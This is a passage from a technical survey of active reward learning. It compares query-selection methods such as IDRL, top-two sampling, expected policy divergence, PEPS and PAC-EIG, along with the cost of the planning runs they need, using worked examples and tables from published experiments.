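The guarantee covers random noise that averages out to zero, but not a person who misunderstands every question about B or changes their mind after RAGE has removed B. RAGE never reconsiders a removed item, and its later measurements only help to distinguish the remaining items. *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity* (2023) adapts RAGE to payoffs that change over time. It also explains that even in ordinary bandits, no algorithm can protect against such changes and still match the best possible performance when payoffs are stable.

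IDRL measures the uncertainty between two policies in nearly the same way as RAGE, but it builds its candidate set by resampling. Suppose B's lead over A has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any answers. B is actually better by 0.5, but the person mistakenly answers −1 to a question with an assumed noise variance of 0.25. B's lead now has a mean of −0.8 and a variance of 0.2. A rule that removed any policy trailing by 0.5 or more would lose B permanently. Thompson sampling still draws B 3.7% of the time, so B should appear in a set of five after about six rounds. Three accurate answers would then put it ahead.

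But the program must still be making queries by then, and resampling has no error guarantee like RAGE's. RAGE gets its guarantee by starting with a complete list of items, which IDRL cannot do when there are too many policies to list.

### What the remedies cost

Drawing more samples works when the posterior is sound but the set is too small. If B has a probability of 20%, 14 samples miss it less than 5% of the time, but they require nearly three times as many planner runs as five samples. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes a bandit method that gradually increases the number of samples and solves a separate optimisation problem for each. With a resampling setting of 1 and a confidence level of 0.05, its formula gives 5 samples in the first round and 14 in the hundredth.

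Keeping old candidates requires no additional planner runs. After 20 rounds with five candidates each, a program has up to 100 policies, many of them from when the posterior was wider. But the variance rule could select an old policy that is now almost certainly bad, so the program needs one of the safeguards described earlier.

Restarting planning from scratch removes the similarity that candidates inherit from earlier training. In the neural-network version of IDRL, training one candidate from scratch for the full ten million steps takes as long as 100 of the usual candidate updates. Restarting one candidate at a time spreads out this extra training.

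The program can also deliberately widen the posterior before sampling from it. In the overconfident example, doubling the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.6 raises B's share of the samples from 0.25% to 8%. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) inflates the variance in bandits so that statistical inference from the resulting data remains valid. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) relates this practice to tempering, which gives each observation less than its full weight. With a Gaussian posterior and a very wide prior, giving each answer a quarter of its full weight doubles the standard deviation.

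Widening the posterior helps only if the program also draws new candidates, because multiplying the whole covariance by a constant does not change which pair in a given set has the largest variance. Widening wastes effort when the original posterior was correct. If A leads by three standard deviations in that posterior, doubling the width raises B's share from 0.13% to 6.7%. In the simulation by Phan and colleagues, samples with 4.5 times the correct standard deviation also led to more regret than exact Thompson sampling.

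### Redrawing until a different policy appears

Top-two sampling prevents candidates from being identical. Russo (2016) proposed it in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* for problems where, as in IDRL, only the final choice matters. Ordinary Thompson sampling works poorly there because once an option has a 95% chance of being the best, it tries another only about once in 20 rounds. Top-two sampling draws one option as usual and measures it with a fixed probability, often one half. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until a different option appears and measures that one.

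Russo compared ordinary Thompson sampling with top-two sampling on five options with success rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%.

IDRL could use the two options as its pair of policies, but each draw would then require a planner run. If the leading policy has probability p, finding a different one takes 1/(1 − p) further draws on average. That is 5 draws at 80%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. The number also varies widely, and at 99% the search takes more than 100 draws 37% of the time. If each planner run took ten minutes, one question at 99% would require about 17 hours of planning on average.

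Even in bandits, where a draw is cheap, this repetition takes noticeable time. Shang, de Heide and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification*, measured 0.00023 seconds per step for top-two sampling and 0.000016 for their alternative, T3C, which needed a similar number of measurements. T3C draws the first option but calculates the second. For policies with Gaussian returns, this would mean choosing the stored policy with the smallest value of

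$$\frac{m^2}{2s^2}$$

where m is the first policy's mean lead and s is the standard deviation of the difference. In the earlier example with a faulty policy C, this value is 0.125 for A and B but 12.5 for A and C. The rule therefore ignores C, which the variance rule would have chosen. It needs no extra planner runs, but it can only choose a policy that the program has already stored.

*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) shows that the first option can be the one with the best results so far instead of a random draw. For IDRL, the natural equivalent is the policy planned for the posterior mean.

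To apply these methods to policies, the program must define when two policies count as different. In a continuous task, almost any two planning runs produce slightly different behavior, so the redrawing could stop at a near copy of the leader. T3C can also favor a near copy, because m²/(2s²) can be small when both m and s are tiny. The program could instead require a minimum difference in return. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) describes how to adapt top-two methods to find any option within ε of the best. Another of Russo's methods, top-two value sampling, ranks each option by how much it is expected to add to the best of the others. With two policies, the expected addition from the trailing one equals the expected loss L used earlier.

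Li, Jamieson and Jain (2023) argue in *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling* that redrawing is not a serious problem in linear bandits. If many draws all agree, the option they agree on is very probably the best, so the search takes many draws only when the problem is nearly solved. For example, if the leading option's posterior probability of being best were below 97%, 100 draws would all agree less than 5% of the time.

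This argument relies on an accurate posterior. In the overconfident example, all 100 draws produce A 78% of the time, although B has a 20% chance of being better. A planner that can never find B would also produce A on every draw. Even a 1% chance of error can matter if the possible loss is large.

### Checking for collapse

The most direct check is to run a smaller version of the 300-sample coverage check described earlier, planning each new policy from scratch with a new random starting point. If the new policies earn noticeably more than the existing candidates under the newly sampled rewards, the candidates have collapsed. If the new policies behave differently but earn almost the same, the difference in behavior is harmless. Fourteen new plans would be enough for a 95% chance of finding B if B had 20% of the posterior.

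A record of this check would also help explain published results. Lindner and colleagues found that the neural-network version of IDRL did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks, including the simulated running robot. They report the returns but not how similar the candidates were, so collapse is only one possible explanation. Their experiments with less frequent updates measure the effect of outdated candidates, which may still differ from one another.

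New plans cannot reveal an overconfident posterior, because the new rewards are also drawn from it. To test the posterior, the program can ask randomly chosen questions and compare the answers with its predictions. About one answer in 20 should fall outside the 95% prediction intervals. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.3 times the correct one and the answers have little noise, about 11 in 20 will fall outside. Twenty such questions may be a lot to ask of one person, but the answers also help train the reward model.

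The planner needs to be tested separately. An engineer can write a reward that clearly favors a different kind of behavior, such as driving in another lane, and run the planner starting from the current candidates. If the resulting policy still behaves like those candidates, their agreement is weak evidence of what the person wants.

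## What replanning costs and how often it pays

IDRL needs one planning run for each candidate policy. With five candidates and a new set before every question, 20 questions take 100 runs, and a final run produces the policy to use. A rule that chooses questions only for their information about the reward needs just the final run. The extra planning is worthwhile if it sufficiently reduces the number of answers needed or sufficiently improves the policy.

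### One planning run per possible question

An older decision-aware rule, expected policy divergence, needs far more planning. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* for robots that practise a skill while a person occasionally rates their attempts. The program describes each attempt by a few measurements, such as the forces at the fingertips, which are called its outcome. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the rating of any outcome. After each batch of attempts, it decides whether to ask the person to rate one.

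The program scores an outcome o by how much a rating would change the next policy:

1. Update the current policy using the reward model as it stands. Call the result π̃.
2. Suppose the person gives o a rating of R. Add this imagined rating to the data and update the same starting policy using the revised model. Call the result π*.
3. Measure the difference between π* and π̃ with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and average it over the plausible ratings.

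$$\mathrm{EPD}(o)=\mathbb E_{R\mid o,D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}_{o,R}\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The program then asks about the outcome with the highest score, provided the score exceeds a threshold that the user sets.

The average in step 3 requires a separate policy update for each imagined rating. Daniel and colleagues tried ten random ratings per outcome, but using just two also worked well, with one set a standard deviation above the predicted rating and the other a standard deviation below. They could leave out the predicted rating because it would not change the model's expected rewards. Using only the lower rating worked about as well as using both, while using only the higher one led to more questions. This may be because a high rating for something the robot already prefers gives it no reason to change, while a low rating does.

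Daniel and colleagues found that expected policy divergence saved the person a good deal of time compared with a standard rule that looks for outcomes likely to beat the best one so far. When a simulated robot learned to swing a pendulum upright, the method led to slightly higher rewards with less than half as many ratings. On a simulated arm with five joints, it stopped asking for ratings once the policy had settled, while the standard rule continued. A real robot learned the pendulum task from about eight ratings, averaged over three trials.

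Daniel and colleagues could do this because each update was only one step of policy learning. Their method gives more weight to attempts with higher predicted rewards and fits a new policy to the weighted attempts, so an imagined rating requires no new attempts. When Lindner and colleagues adapted the rule for comparison with IDRL, they replaced each small update with a complete planning run. They used only one optimistic answer per question, but this still requires one run for every possible question and another for π̃.

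The table gives the number of runs needed to choose one question in their gridworld of 100 states.

| Query rule | Rate one state | Compare two states |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the reward | 0 | 0 |
| IDRL, new candidates every five questions | 1 on average | 1 on average |
| IDRL, new candidates every question | 5 | 5 |
| Expected policy divergence, one imagined answer | 101 | 4,951 |
| Expected policy divergence, two imagined answers | 201 | 9,901 |

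An exact solver can handle this many runs in a small gridworld. For the simulated robots, Lindner and colleagues found that the method required too much computation to test. If each of 100 possible questions needs a 13-minute run, choosing a single question takes about 22 hours, and choosing 20 takes more than two weeks.

The additional planning did not produce better questions in the gridworld either, where IDRL reached lower regret. Lindner and colleagues point out that the question most likely to change the policy may not be the one most likely to improve it. In the gridworld, they measured change by counting the states where the two policies take different actions. A question that could switch the robot between two nearly equal routes can therefore score as highly as one that could prevent a large loss.

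*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies which states to label with rewards on a limited budget, and its greedy method also needs repeated training. The method trains a policy for each state it could label next, then picks the state that helps most. Choosing 20 of 100 states this way takes 1,810 training runs. It also requires measuring each policy's true performance, which IDRL does not. The greedy choice was often close to the best possible one, but simple rules that need no such training, such as labeling the most visited states, also worked well in some environments.

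### How often the simulated robots needed new candidates

Lindner and colleagues measured in 2021 what happens when IDRL plans less often. In their Corridor tasks, a simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant", must move along a row of 13 cells and stop at a goal cell. A simulated person rates short clips of movement by the robot's speed towards the goal. The clips come from a fixed exploration policy that travels the whole corridor, so replanning changes which clips IDRL picks but not which are available.

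The table shows the regret after 20 questions. The hours marked with an asterisk are estimates.

| Query rule | Planning runs for candidates | Swimmer: regret | Swimmer: hours | Ant: regret | Ant: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0 | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 2–3 | 15 ± 1 | 2–3 |
| Information about the reward | 0 | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 2–3 | 17.2 ± 0.5 | 2–3 |
| Expected improvement on the best rating | 0 | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 2–3 | 17.5 ± 0.8 | 2–3 |
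| IDRL, 1 candidate update | 5 | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 20 | 12 ± 1 | 10 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 10 | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 21* | 8 ± 1 | 12* |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 20 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 23* | 5 ± 1 | 15* |
| IDRL, 20 updates | 100 | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 40 | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 40 |

Even the single update at the start led to lower regret than the simpler rules. The five candidate policies from that update came from rewards drawn before the person had answered any queries, but they still reflected how the robot can move.

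Most of the benefit came from the first few updates. Going from one update to four reduced the swimmer's regret by 4.8 and the ant's by 7. The next 16 updates reduced the swimmer's regret by only 0.4, which could easily be chance if the ± figures are standard errors, as they are in the paper's plots. They reduced the ant's regret by 2.8, a little over twice the combined standard error. Replanning every five questions was therefore about as good as replanning every time for the swimmer, but probably not for the ant.

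The published times also allow a rough estimate of what each update costs. Suppose every update takes h hours and everything else takes F hours, so that a run with U updates takes

$$T(U)=F+hU$$

For the swimmer, T(20) is about 40 hours and T(1) about 20, so h = 20/19, or about 1.05 hours per update and 13 minutes per planning run. Everything else (F) takes about 19 hours. For the ant, an update takes about 1.6 hours, a planning run about 19 minutes, and everything else about 8 hours.

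Even if generating new candidates took no time, IDRL would therefore still need about 19 of its 40 hours on the swimmer, while the simpler rules need two or three. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra calculations IDRL does to choose a question, but they do not explain why these take so much longer for the swimmer than for the ant. The reward model in these tasks has only 39 weights, and a program that works with the weights directly needs about 1,600 multiplications to score a clip. A more efficient implementation could probably remove most of the time the extra calculations take.

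*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that training several policies does not scale to tasks where agents take a lot of computation to train. The Corridor results only partly answer this objection, since they show that IDRL can work with a fifth of the planning runs, but even a single update requires five runs.

### Three extra policies in the neural-network version

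The neural-network version of IDRL trains four policies, the main one and three candidates, while the simpler query rules train one. It took about 80 GPU hours, compared with about 20 for the simpler rules. After 1,400 comparisons, its average score over eight simulated robot tasks was higher than theirs. It did clearly better with a hopping robot, about the same with a walking robot, and worse than random questions on a few tasks.

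The neural version's 60 extra GPU hours amount to less than three minutes per comparison. In the swimmer's corridor, IDRL with 20 updates used nearly two extra hours per question. The neural version takes less time per question because its total is spread over many more questions and it never trains a candidate from scratch. Training all three candidates from scratch at each of its 100 updates would take about 6,000 GPU hours.

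Lindner and colleagues tested different update schedules, but every schedule divided up the same amount of training, so the test does not show what additional planning would achieve. More frequent updates make the candidates more current but increase planner error.

They ran this test only on the running robot. Another robot might need longer training on each reward, or more recent rewards, so the same schedule could work poorly for it.

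Undertrained candidates are a bigger problem because so many of the questions come early in training. The program receives 350 comparisons before training begins and the other 1,050 during training, at a rate proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps so far. With the paper's 1,000 batches, about 39% of the 1,050 come in the first 1% of training. If the 100 updates are evenly spaced, each candidate has been updated at most once by then, so IDRL chooses about 400 questions by comparing policies that have barely started to learn. In the second half of training, it updates the candidates another 50 times but asks only about 100 questions. Moving more of the candidates' training to the beginning would fit this schedule better.

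### When an update is worth its price

Let c be the cost of one planning run, N the number of candidates and p the price of an answer, including the person's time. An update that saves k answers pays for itself if

$$Nc<kp$$

If computing costs $1 an hour, a swimmer update costs about $1.05. The 20-update run costs about $37.50 more than a simple query rule because it takes about 37.5 hours longer. The table shows how many answers IDRL would have to save at three prices.

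| Price of an answer | Answers each update must save | Answers the whole run must save |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50, one minute of a person paid $30 an hour | 2.1 | 75 |
| $10, a short review by a specialist | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| $3,000, a laboratory test | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

The last row is realistic in drug discovery. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, checking whether one proposed molecule works and is safe takes weeks of laboratory work and costs thousands of dollars. When each check takes that long and costs that much, a program should replan before every question if replanning has any real chance of improving the choice.

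In the first row, the program could ask 75 more random questions for the same money, 95 in total. Lindner and colleagues' results do not show whether that would be enough to match IDRL. For the neural version, at $2 per GPU hour, the extra policies cost $120, as much as 240 answers at $0.50 each. IDRL is then worth using if it would take more than 1,640 random comparisons to reach the same score.

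One experiment, Regan and Boutilier's dementia-care simulation, measured the answers saved. About two minutes of updating in total saved more than 20 answers, which would be worthwhile almost however one weighs that time against the answers.

The Corridor experiment holds the number of questions fixed and measures regret, so the rule needs a different form. If each unit of regret costs d dollars over the time the policy is in use, an update pays for itself when Nc is less than d times the regret it removes. Going from one update to four costs less than $1 per unit of regret removed for both robots. Going from four to 20 costs about $9 per unit for the ant and $42 for the swimmer. The swimmer's figure assumes that its small improvement is real.

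The same reasoning gives a rough rule for how long to keep a candidate set. Suppose the first question after an update is well chosen, but the chance of wasting a question then rises by w with each further answer. If the program updates every n questions, the average cost per question of updating and of wasted answers is

$$\frac{Nc}{n}+\frac{pw(n-1)}{2}$$

This is smallest when

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{2Nc}{pw}}$$

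With an update cost of $1.05 and w = 0.05, the best interval is about nine questions if answers cost $0.50 each and two if they cost $10. Because the formula takes a square root, a guess for w that is four times too high only halves the interval. But answers that are unlikely under the model can make candidates outdated much faster than the formula assumes, so the program should also replan after a large change in the posterior.

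### Reusing solutions from a cache

Researchers have measured similar savings in predict-then-optimize problems, where a model predicts unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's electricity prices, and a solver uses the predictions to make a decision, such as when to run each machine. Decision-focused learning trains the model to improve the decisions, not just the predictions. This usually requires solving an optimisation problem for every training example in every pass through the data.

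Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020) reduced that computation in *Contrastive Losses and Solution Caching for Predict-and-Optimize*. Their program stores every solution it finds. When it needs another, it calls the solver with 5% probability and otherwise uses the stored solution that scores best under the current prediction. They tested this with two existing training methods, SPO+ and Blackbox, on knapsack and machine-scheduling problems.

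| Task | SPO+: seconds per pass | SPO+: change in regret | Blackbox: seconds per pass | Blackbox: change in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, capacity 60 | 2 → 0.5 | −0.5% | 4.5 → 0.5 | +3.5% |
| Knapsack, capacity 120 | 2 → 0.5 | −3.5% | 4 → 0.5 | +7.0% |
| Knapsack, capacity 180 | 2 → 0.5 | +12% | 4 → 0.5 | +0.6% |
| Scheduling 1 | 6.5 → 2 | −0.3% | 14 → 1 | +7.3% |
| Scheduling 2 | 12 → 2 | +0.4% | 26.5 → 0.5 | +1.4% |
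| Scheduling 3 | 21 → 3.5 | +0.8% | 42.5 → 1.5 | +3.8% |

Mulamba and colleagues conclude that caching has no significant effect on regret. That slightly understates the effect, since regret rose in nine of the twelve comparisons. Most of the increases are small compared with the variation between runs, but the 12% and 7.3% increases are not. Even so, training with caching was at least three times faster in every case.

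On a third task, matching related scientific papers, they judged the cached methods not good enough. The cache was probably not the main problem, because SPO+ and Blackbox without a cache also did little or no better than ordinary training on two of the three versions of this task, where the links between papers were very hard to predict.

A reward learner can use a cache in the same way. The lookup table in the driving simulation is similar, although it checks the solver's results rather than replacing it. If IDRL called the planner for only 5% of its sampled rewards, it would need about five planner runs for 20 questions instead of 100, plus those needed to fill the cache.

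Filling the cache is harder in reward learning, however. Mulamba and colleagues' training data contain the true prices, so their cache starts with the best decision for every example. A reward learner can fill its cache only with plans for rewards it has guessed, so good policies may be missing. A cache with few policies will also return the same ones repeatedly, which can leave little variety among the candidates.

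Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025) left cached methods out of their experiments in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, citing earlier evidence that caching usually worsens decisions. Their own method keeps prices instead of solutions. Solving a problem with limited capacity also reveals how much each unit of capacity is worth, and the program charges these prices when it scores later choices. It calls the solver only once every U passes through the data. If training on one example takes time T_M and solving its problem takes T_O, the average time per example in each pass is

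$$T_M+\frac{T_O}{U}$$

If solving takes 20 times as long as training, then training with a solver call in every pass takes 21 times as long as training alone, while training with a call every 20 passes takes twice as long.

Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues tested the method on knapsack problems and on assigning people to places. Solving once, before training, led to low regret. On the larger problems, a method that calls the solver at every step eventually did slightly better, but took roughly 100 times as long to do so. Most of the planning in the swimmer experiments also achieved very little. But their single solve used the true values, which a reward learner does not have. That may be why IDRL lost more from planning only once.

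### Starting from the previous plan

A warm start begins a planning run from an earlier solution. With an exact solver, this saves time without affecting the quality of the result. In the linear program for visitation frequencies, a new reward changes the objective but not the constraints, so the old frequencies are still a valid starting point, and the solver continues until it reaches an optimum. With a neural-network planner that stops after a fixed number of steps, a warm start may affect quality, because it saves time partly by leaving the planning unfinished. The resulting candidates may be too similar.

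Sometimes the program can avoid planning by checking whether an old policy is still optimal. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a solution to a linear problem is optimal if none of its neighbors is better. Their training method compares the best solution with precomputed neighbors, and it greatly reduces computing time with little loss in decision quality.

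The same kind of check works for a stored policy, whose neighbors are the policies that differ from it in one state's action. If no neighbor has a higher return than the stored policy under a newly sampled reward, the program can skip that planning run. Like πWitness, the check requires known transition probabilities and some chance of starting in every state. It saves the most planning late in learning, when the sampled rewards are similar and often lead to the same policy.

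### Planning while the person thinks

The program can also plan while it waits for an answer, as Regan and Boutilier's does in its ten-second updates. This reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation. For a comparison with two possible answers, the program can prepare a candidate set for each and keep the one that matches the answer. That doubles the number of planning runs, but the candidates are up to date as soon as the person responds.

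For the swimmer, an update takes about 13 minutes even with five computers working in parallel. If the person needs a minute per answer, a 20-question session lasts 20 minutes, which is enough for only one new set. Counting the initial set, that makes two updates, which left a regret of 5.1 instead of 2.4 in the Corridor experiment. By contrast, a laboratory test that takes weeks leaves time for thousands of planning runs.

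### One policy for many rewards

The most radical way to save computation is to train a single policy network that takes the reward weights as input along with the state. Once trained, this reward-conditioned policy can act on a newly sampled reward without another planning run.

A recent result from predict-then-optimize suggests that this can quickly save more time than it takes. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) train a network to solve routing problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, without showing it any correct solutions. They then use the network in place of the solver while training the prediction model. Even counting the time to train the network, their method was faster than the other decision-focused methods they tested, and it made better decisions than most of them. Replacing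 the solver with the network in existing methods also reduced the computation needed for training.

Whether a reward learner would benefit from the network depends on how many plans it needs. Suppose training the network takes as long as 50 ordinary planning runs. IDRL with 20 updates uses 100 runs, so the network would halve the planning time. With four updates, IDRL uses 20 runs, so the network would more than double the planning time. The network would be much more useful for methods that need many plans. At 13 minutes per run, the 300-sample coverage check takes about 63 hours with an ordinary planner, and expected policy divergence needs 101 runs for a single gridworld question.

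A network's mistakes are likely to be systematic, so all the candidates may lack the same kind of behavior. An engineer can limit the effect of these mistakes by using the network only to generate the candidates and an ordinary planner to compute the final policy.

In a large environment, the program also still has to simulate each candidate to estimate its visitation frequencies.

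## Choosing queries without a stored set of policies

IDRL has to plan a policy and compute its visitation frequencies before it can use that policy to choose a question. Several other methods choose questions without comparing a stored set of policies. They still need to plan, but at different points, so a bad plan affects them differently.

### Looking for rewards that change the plan

Li and colleagues' *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling* introduces PEPS, an algorithm that solves the transductive linear bandit. For reward learning, PEPS needs only a way to sample rewards and a planner that returns the best policy for each sample, and it never lists the policies.

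PEPS aims to learn which policy is best at the fastest possible rate. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the program spends a share λ_c of its T questions on each question c. The chance of choosing the wrong policy then falls roughly as e^(−τT), where

$$\tau=\min_{r'}\;\tfrac12\sum_c\lambda_c\,\big(c^{\top}r'-c^{\top}r\big)^2$$

and r′ ranges over the rewards that have a different best policy from the true reward r. The minimum picks out the alternative that is hardest to rule out, because it changes the best policy while predicting nearly the same answers. Some older methods find this alternative by solving a separate problem for every policy, which is hopeless with 5¹⁰⁰ of them. PEPS samples alternatives instead:

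1. Estimate the reward from the answers so far and plan for it.
2. Draw rewards from a Gaussian around the estimate until the planner returns a different policy.
3. Score each possible question by the squared difference between the answers that the estimated and sampled rewards predict. Give more weight to questions with high scores.
4. Choose the next question at random according to the weights. With a probability that shrinks over time, choose it from a fixed mixture that covers every part of the reward instead.

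PEPS only has to determine whether the sampled reward changes the best policy; it does not use the new policy's visitation frequencies. With known transition probabilities, the single-action check described earlier could detect such a change with one planning run per question instead of one per draw.

Li and colleagues prove that PEPS eventually reaches the highest possible τ, so no fixed way of dividing up the questions does better in the long run. We can infer little from this about the first 20 questions. In the version they analyze, PEPS draws question t from the fixed mixture with probability t^(−1/4), so about 12 of the first 20 questions would come from the mixture. The proof also requires periodic restarts, which would raise that number. PEPS has no rule for when to stop, because the usual test again requires a separate calculation for every policy.

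PEPS can also ask wasteful questions that IDRL would avoid. In the food example, a sampled reward that makes the other route better must change the value of the apple or the corn. By chance, it will usually change the cherry's value too, so PEPS gives some weight to asking about the cherry. This weight shrinks as the program learns the cherry's value.

Near ties are a bigger problem, because PEPS is designed to identify the best policy even when another is almost as good. If the apple is better than the corn by 0.01 and the noise variance is 1, it takes over 100,000 ratings to reduce the chance of error to 5%.

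Li and colleagues compared PEPS with ordinary Thompson sampling and with LinGame, which solves a problem for every option. The table gives the number of measurements each method needed to identify the best option with 95% probability.

| Test | PEPS | LinGame | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 options, 2 dimensions | 1,606 | 1,500 | Over 5,000 |
| 20 options, 6 dimensions | 476 | 282 | 1,046 |
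| Best 3 of 12 items | 22,518 | Over 30,000 | Not applicable |

In the test with three options, two are almost identical, and the best way to tell them apart is to measure the third, which is clearly worse. Thompson sampling seldom measures the third option. For these tests, Li and colleagues left out the restarts and the fixed mixture, so the results do not directly test the version in their proof.

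While the chance of error was above 1%, PEPS usually needed fewer than 30 draws to find a different best option. With 20,000 options, each step took 17 milliseconds, compared with 127 for LinGame. A planning run for the simulated swimmer takes 13 minutes, so 30 draws with one run each would take six and a half hours.

### When the planner misjudges a sample

The proof for PEPS assumes an exact planner. If the planner returns a different policy by mistake, PEPS accepts a reward that does not change the best policy, and the next question may help rule out an alternative that never mattered. These mistakes become more common among the accepted rewards as learning continues. For example, if the planner makes such a mistake in 5% of runs and only 1% of the sampled rewards actually change the best policy, about 83% of the rewards PEPS accepts are mistakes.

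The opposite problem arises if the planner cannot find policy B and returns the current policy instead. PEPS then rejects every reward that favors B. The fixed mixture still queries every part of the reward, so the estimate keeps improving, but the final planning run cannot return B either.

PEPS does better than IDRL in the earlier example with three routes and the 80% rule. The program has the correct values for routes 2 and 3, 0.82 and 0.7, but still estimates route 1 at 0.5, so the planner returns route 3. If PEPS now draws a reward of 0.95 for route 1, the requirement rises to 0.76 and the planner returns route 2 instead.

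PEPS accepts this sample because the policy has changed. The sampled and estimated rewards differ mainly at the end of route 1, so PEPS gives the most weight to asking about it, even though the planner has never returned that route. IDRL would not ask this question, and an accurate answer reduces the final regret from 0.20 to 0.08.

### Asking about the first boundary

Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026), in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, look for questions at the edge of the region where the current decision is optimal. They study linear programs in general, which include the one for visitation frequencies. For policies, their algorithm works as follows:

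1. Pick any reward that fits the answers so far and plan for it.
2. For each policy that differs from the planned one in a single state's action, solve a linear program to see whether any remaining reward makes that neighbor better.
3. If no remaining reward does, stop, because the planned policy is optimal for all of them.
4. Otherwise, draw a straight line from the reward in step 1 to a remaining reward that makes a neighbor better. Find the first point on the line where a neighbor ties with the planned policy, and ask for the exact difference in return between the two.

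An invented example shows why the first tie matters. Let a be A's lead over B, and let b be B's lead over C. Suppose a is known to be between −0.5 and 1, and b between −1 and −0.3. B can never be the best policy, because C always beats it by at least 0.3.

The program starts at a = 1 and b = 0.2, where A is best, and draws a line to a = −0.5 and b = −1, where both B and C beat A. The line first reaches a tie between A and C, at a = 0.75 and b = 0. It reaches a tie between A and B only at a = 0 and b = −0.6, where C is already better than both. The program therefore queries the difference between A and C, and the answer settles the choice.

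If it had asked about A and B instead and learned that a was 0.6, b could still be anywhere from −1 to 0.3. Ye and colleagues use an example with a square to make the same point about choosing the wrong boundary.

The number of questions is at most d*, the number of independent directions in which visitation frequencies differ among the policies that could be best. Earlier answers fix the value of any combination of the earlier questions, but the difference in return that a new question measures is still positive under some remaining rewards and negative under others. Each new question is therefore independent of the earlier ones. In the food example, only two policies can be best, so d* is 1 and one exact comparison of their returns is enough.

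The method also never needs more questions than there are unknown reward parameters, since each answer removes at least one dimension from the set of remaining rewards. Even in Regan and Boutilier's problems with eight parameters and thousands of nondominated policies, it would need at most eight questions. But eight well-chosen exact ratings could also reveal the whole reward, so the method saves questions only when it can stop sooner.

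The planner runs at most d* + 1 times. With 100 states, 5 actions and d* = 10, that is at most 11 planning runs and 4,400 smaller linear programs. Because the check covers every remaining reward, there are no candidate policies that could be missing or collapse.

A bad plan cannot pass the check either, because step 2 detects any single change of action that improves it. The program can then keep making such improvements until the plan is optimal. Like πWitness, this requires known transition probabilities and some chance of starting in every state.

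The method relies heavily on exact answers. A person who says only which policy is better does not give the exact difference in return, so the limit of d* questions no longer applies. As in Regan and Boutilier's method, a wrong answer can also permanently rule out the true reward.

Ye and colleagues also consider asking many people the same fixed list of questions. Finding the shortest list that works for every possible reward is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They instead build a list by running the algorithm for one person after another and keeping every question it asks. With d* = 10 and 1,000 earlier users, their bound implies with 95% confidence that the list will fail to determine the best decision for at most 26% of new users. With 10,000 earlier users, the limit is 2.6%.

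### Regret for each state and action

PAC-EIG, a method by Bajgar and colleagues, learns from demonstrations. The program chooses a state, and a person shows what to do from there, for a single step or a whole trajectory. The method assumes that the person chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ_r(s, a)), where Q_r(s, a) is the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means fewer mistakes.

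For each state and action, the program considers how much better that action might be than the current policy's choice:

$$R(s,a)=\max\{0,\;Q_r(s,a)-Q_r(s,\pi(s))\}$$

Let ε be the total loss the user will accept. The program classifies each R(s, a) as zero, less than (1 − γ)ε, or at least (1 − γ)ε. If no R(s, a) falls in the last category, the policy's total loss is at most ε.

Let E stand for all these categories together, and ŷ for the predicted demonstration from state s. PAC-EIG picks the state where the demonstration should give the most information about E, which it estimates from M posterior samples:

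$$I(\hat y;E\mid s,D)\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\log p(y_i\mid E_i,s)-\log p(y_i\mid s)\big]$$

Here y_i is a demonstration simulated from sample i, and E_i contains that sample's categories.

Bajgar and colleagues explain why information about total regret is not enough for choosing queries. Suppose a policy takes a safe action worth 0. One of two other actions is worth 50 and the other −100, but the program does not know which. The regret is certainly 50, so no query can add information about it, even though one demonstration could show how to avoid it. PAC-EIG treats each action separately, so it counts the demonstration as useful.

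When choosing a query, it also helps to know which decision the regret comes from. In another of their examples, an agent makes a choice worth either 2 or −2, then one worth either 10 or −10, without knowing which action is better in either. ActiveVaR, an earlier rule that queries the starting state with the highest plausible regret, selects the first choice to query if the discount factor γ is above 0.8, because a run that starts there can lose on both choices. With γ = 0.9 and equal chances of starting at either choice, learning the better action for the first choice reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while learning it for the second reduces the expected regret to 1.

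PAC-EIG comes with a guarantee. For a chosen δ of at most 0.5, the expected number of single-step demonstrations needed for a policy that loses no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ is at most

$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof shows that until such a policy exists, some state always offers at least a fixed minimum of expected information. The program starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it must eventually run out of things to learn.

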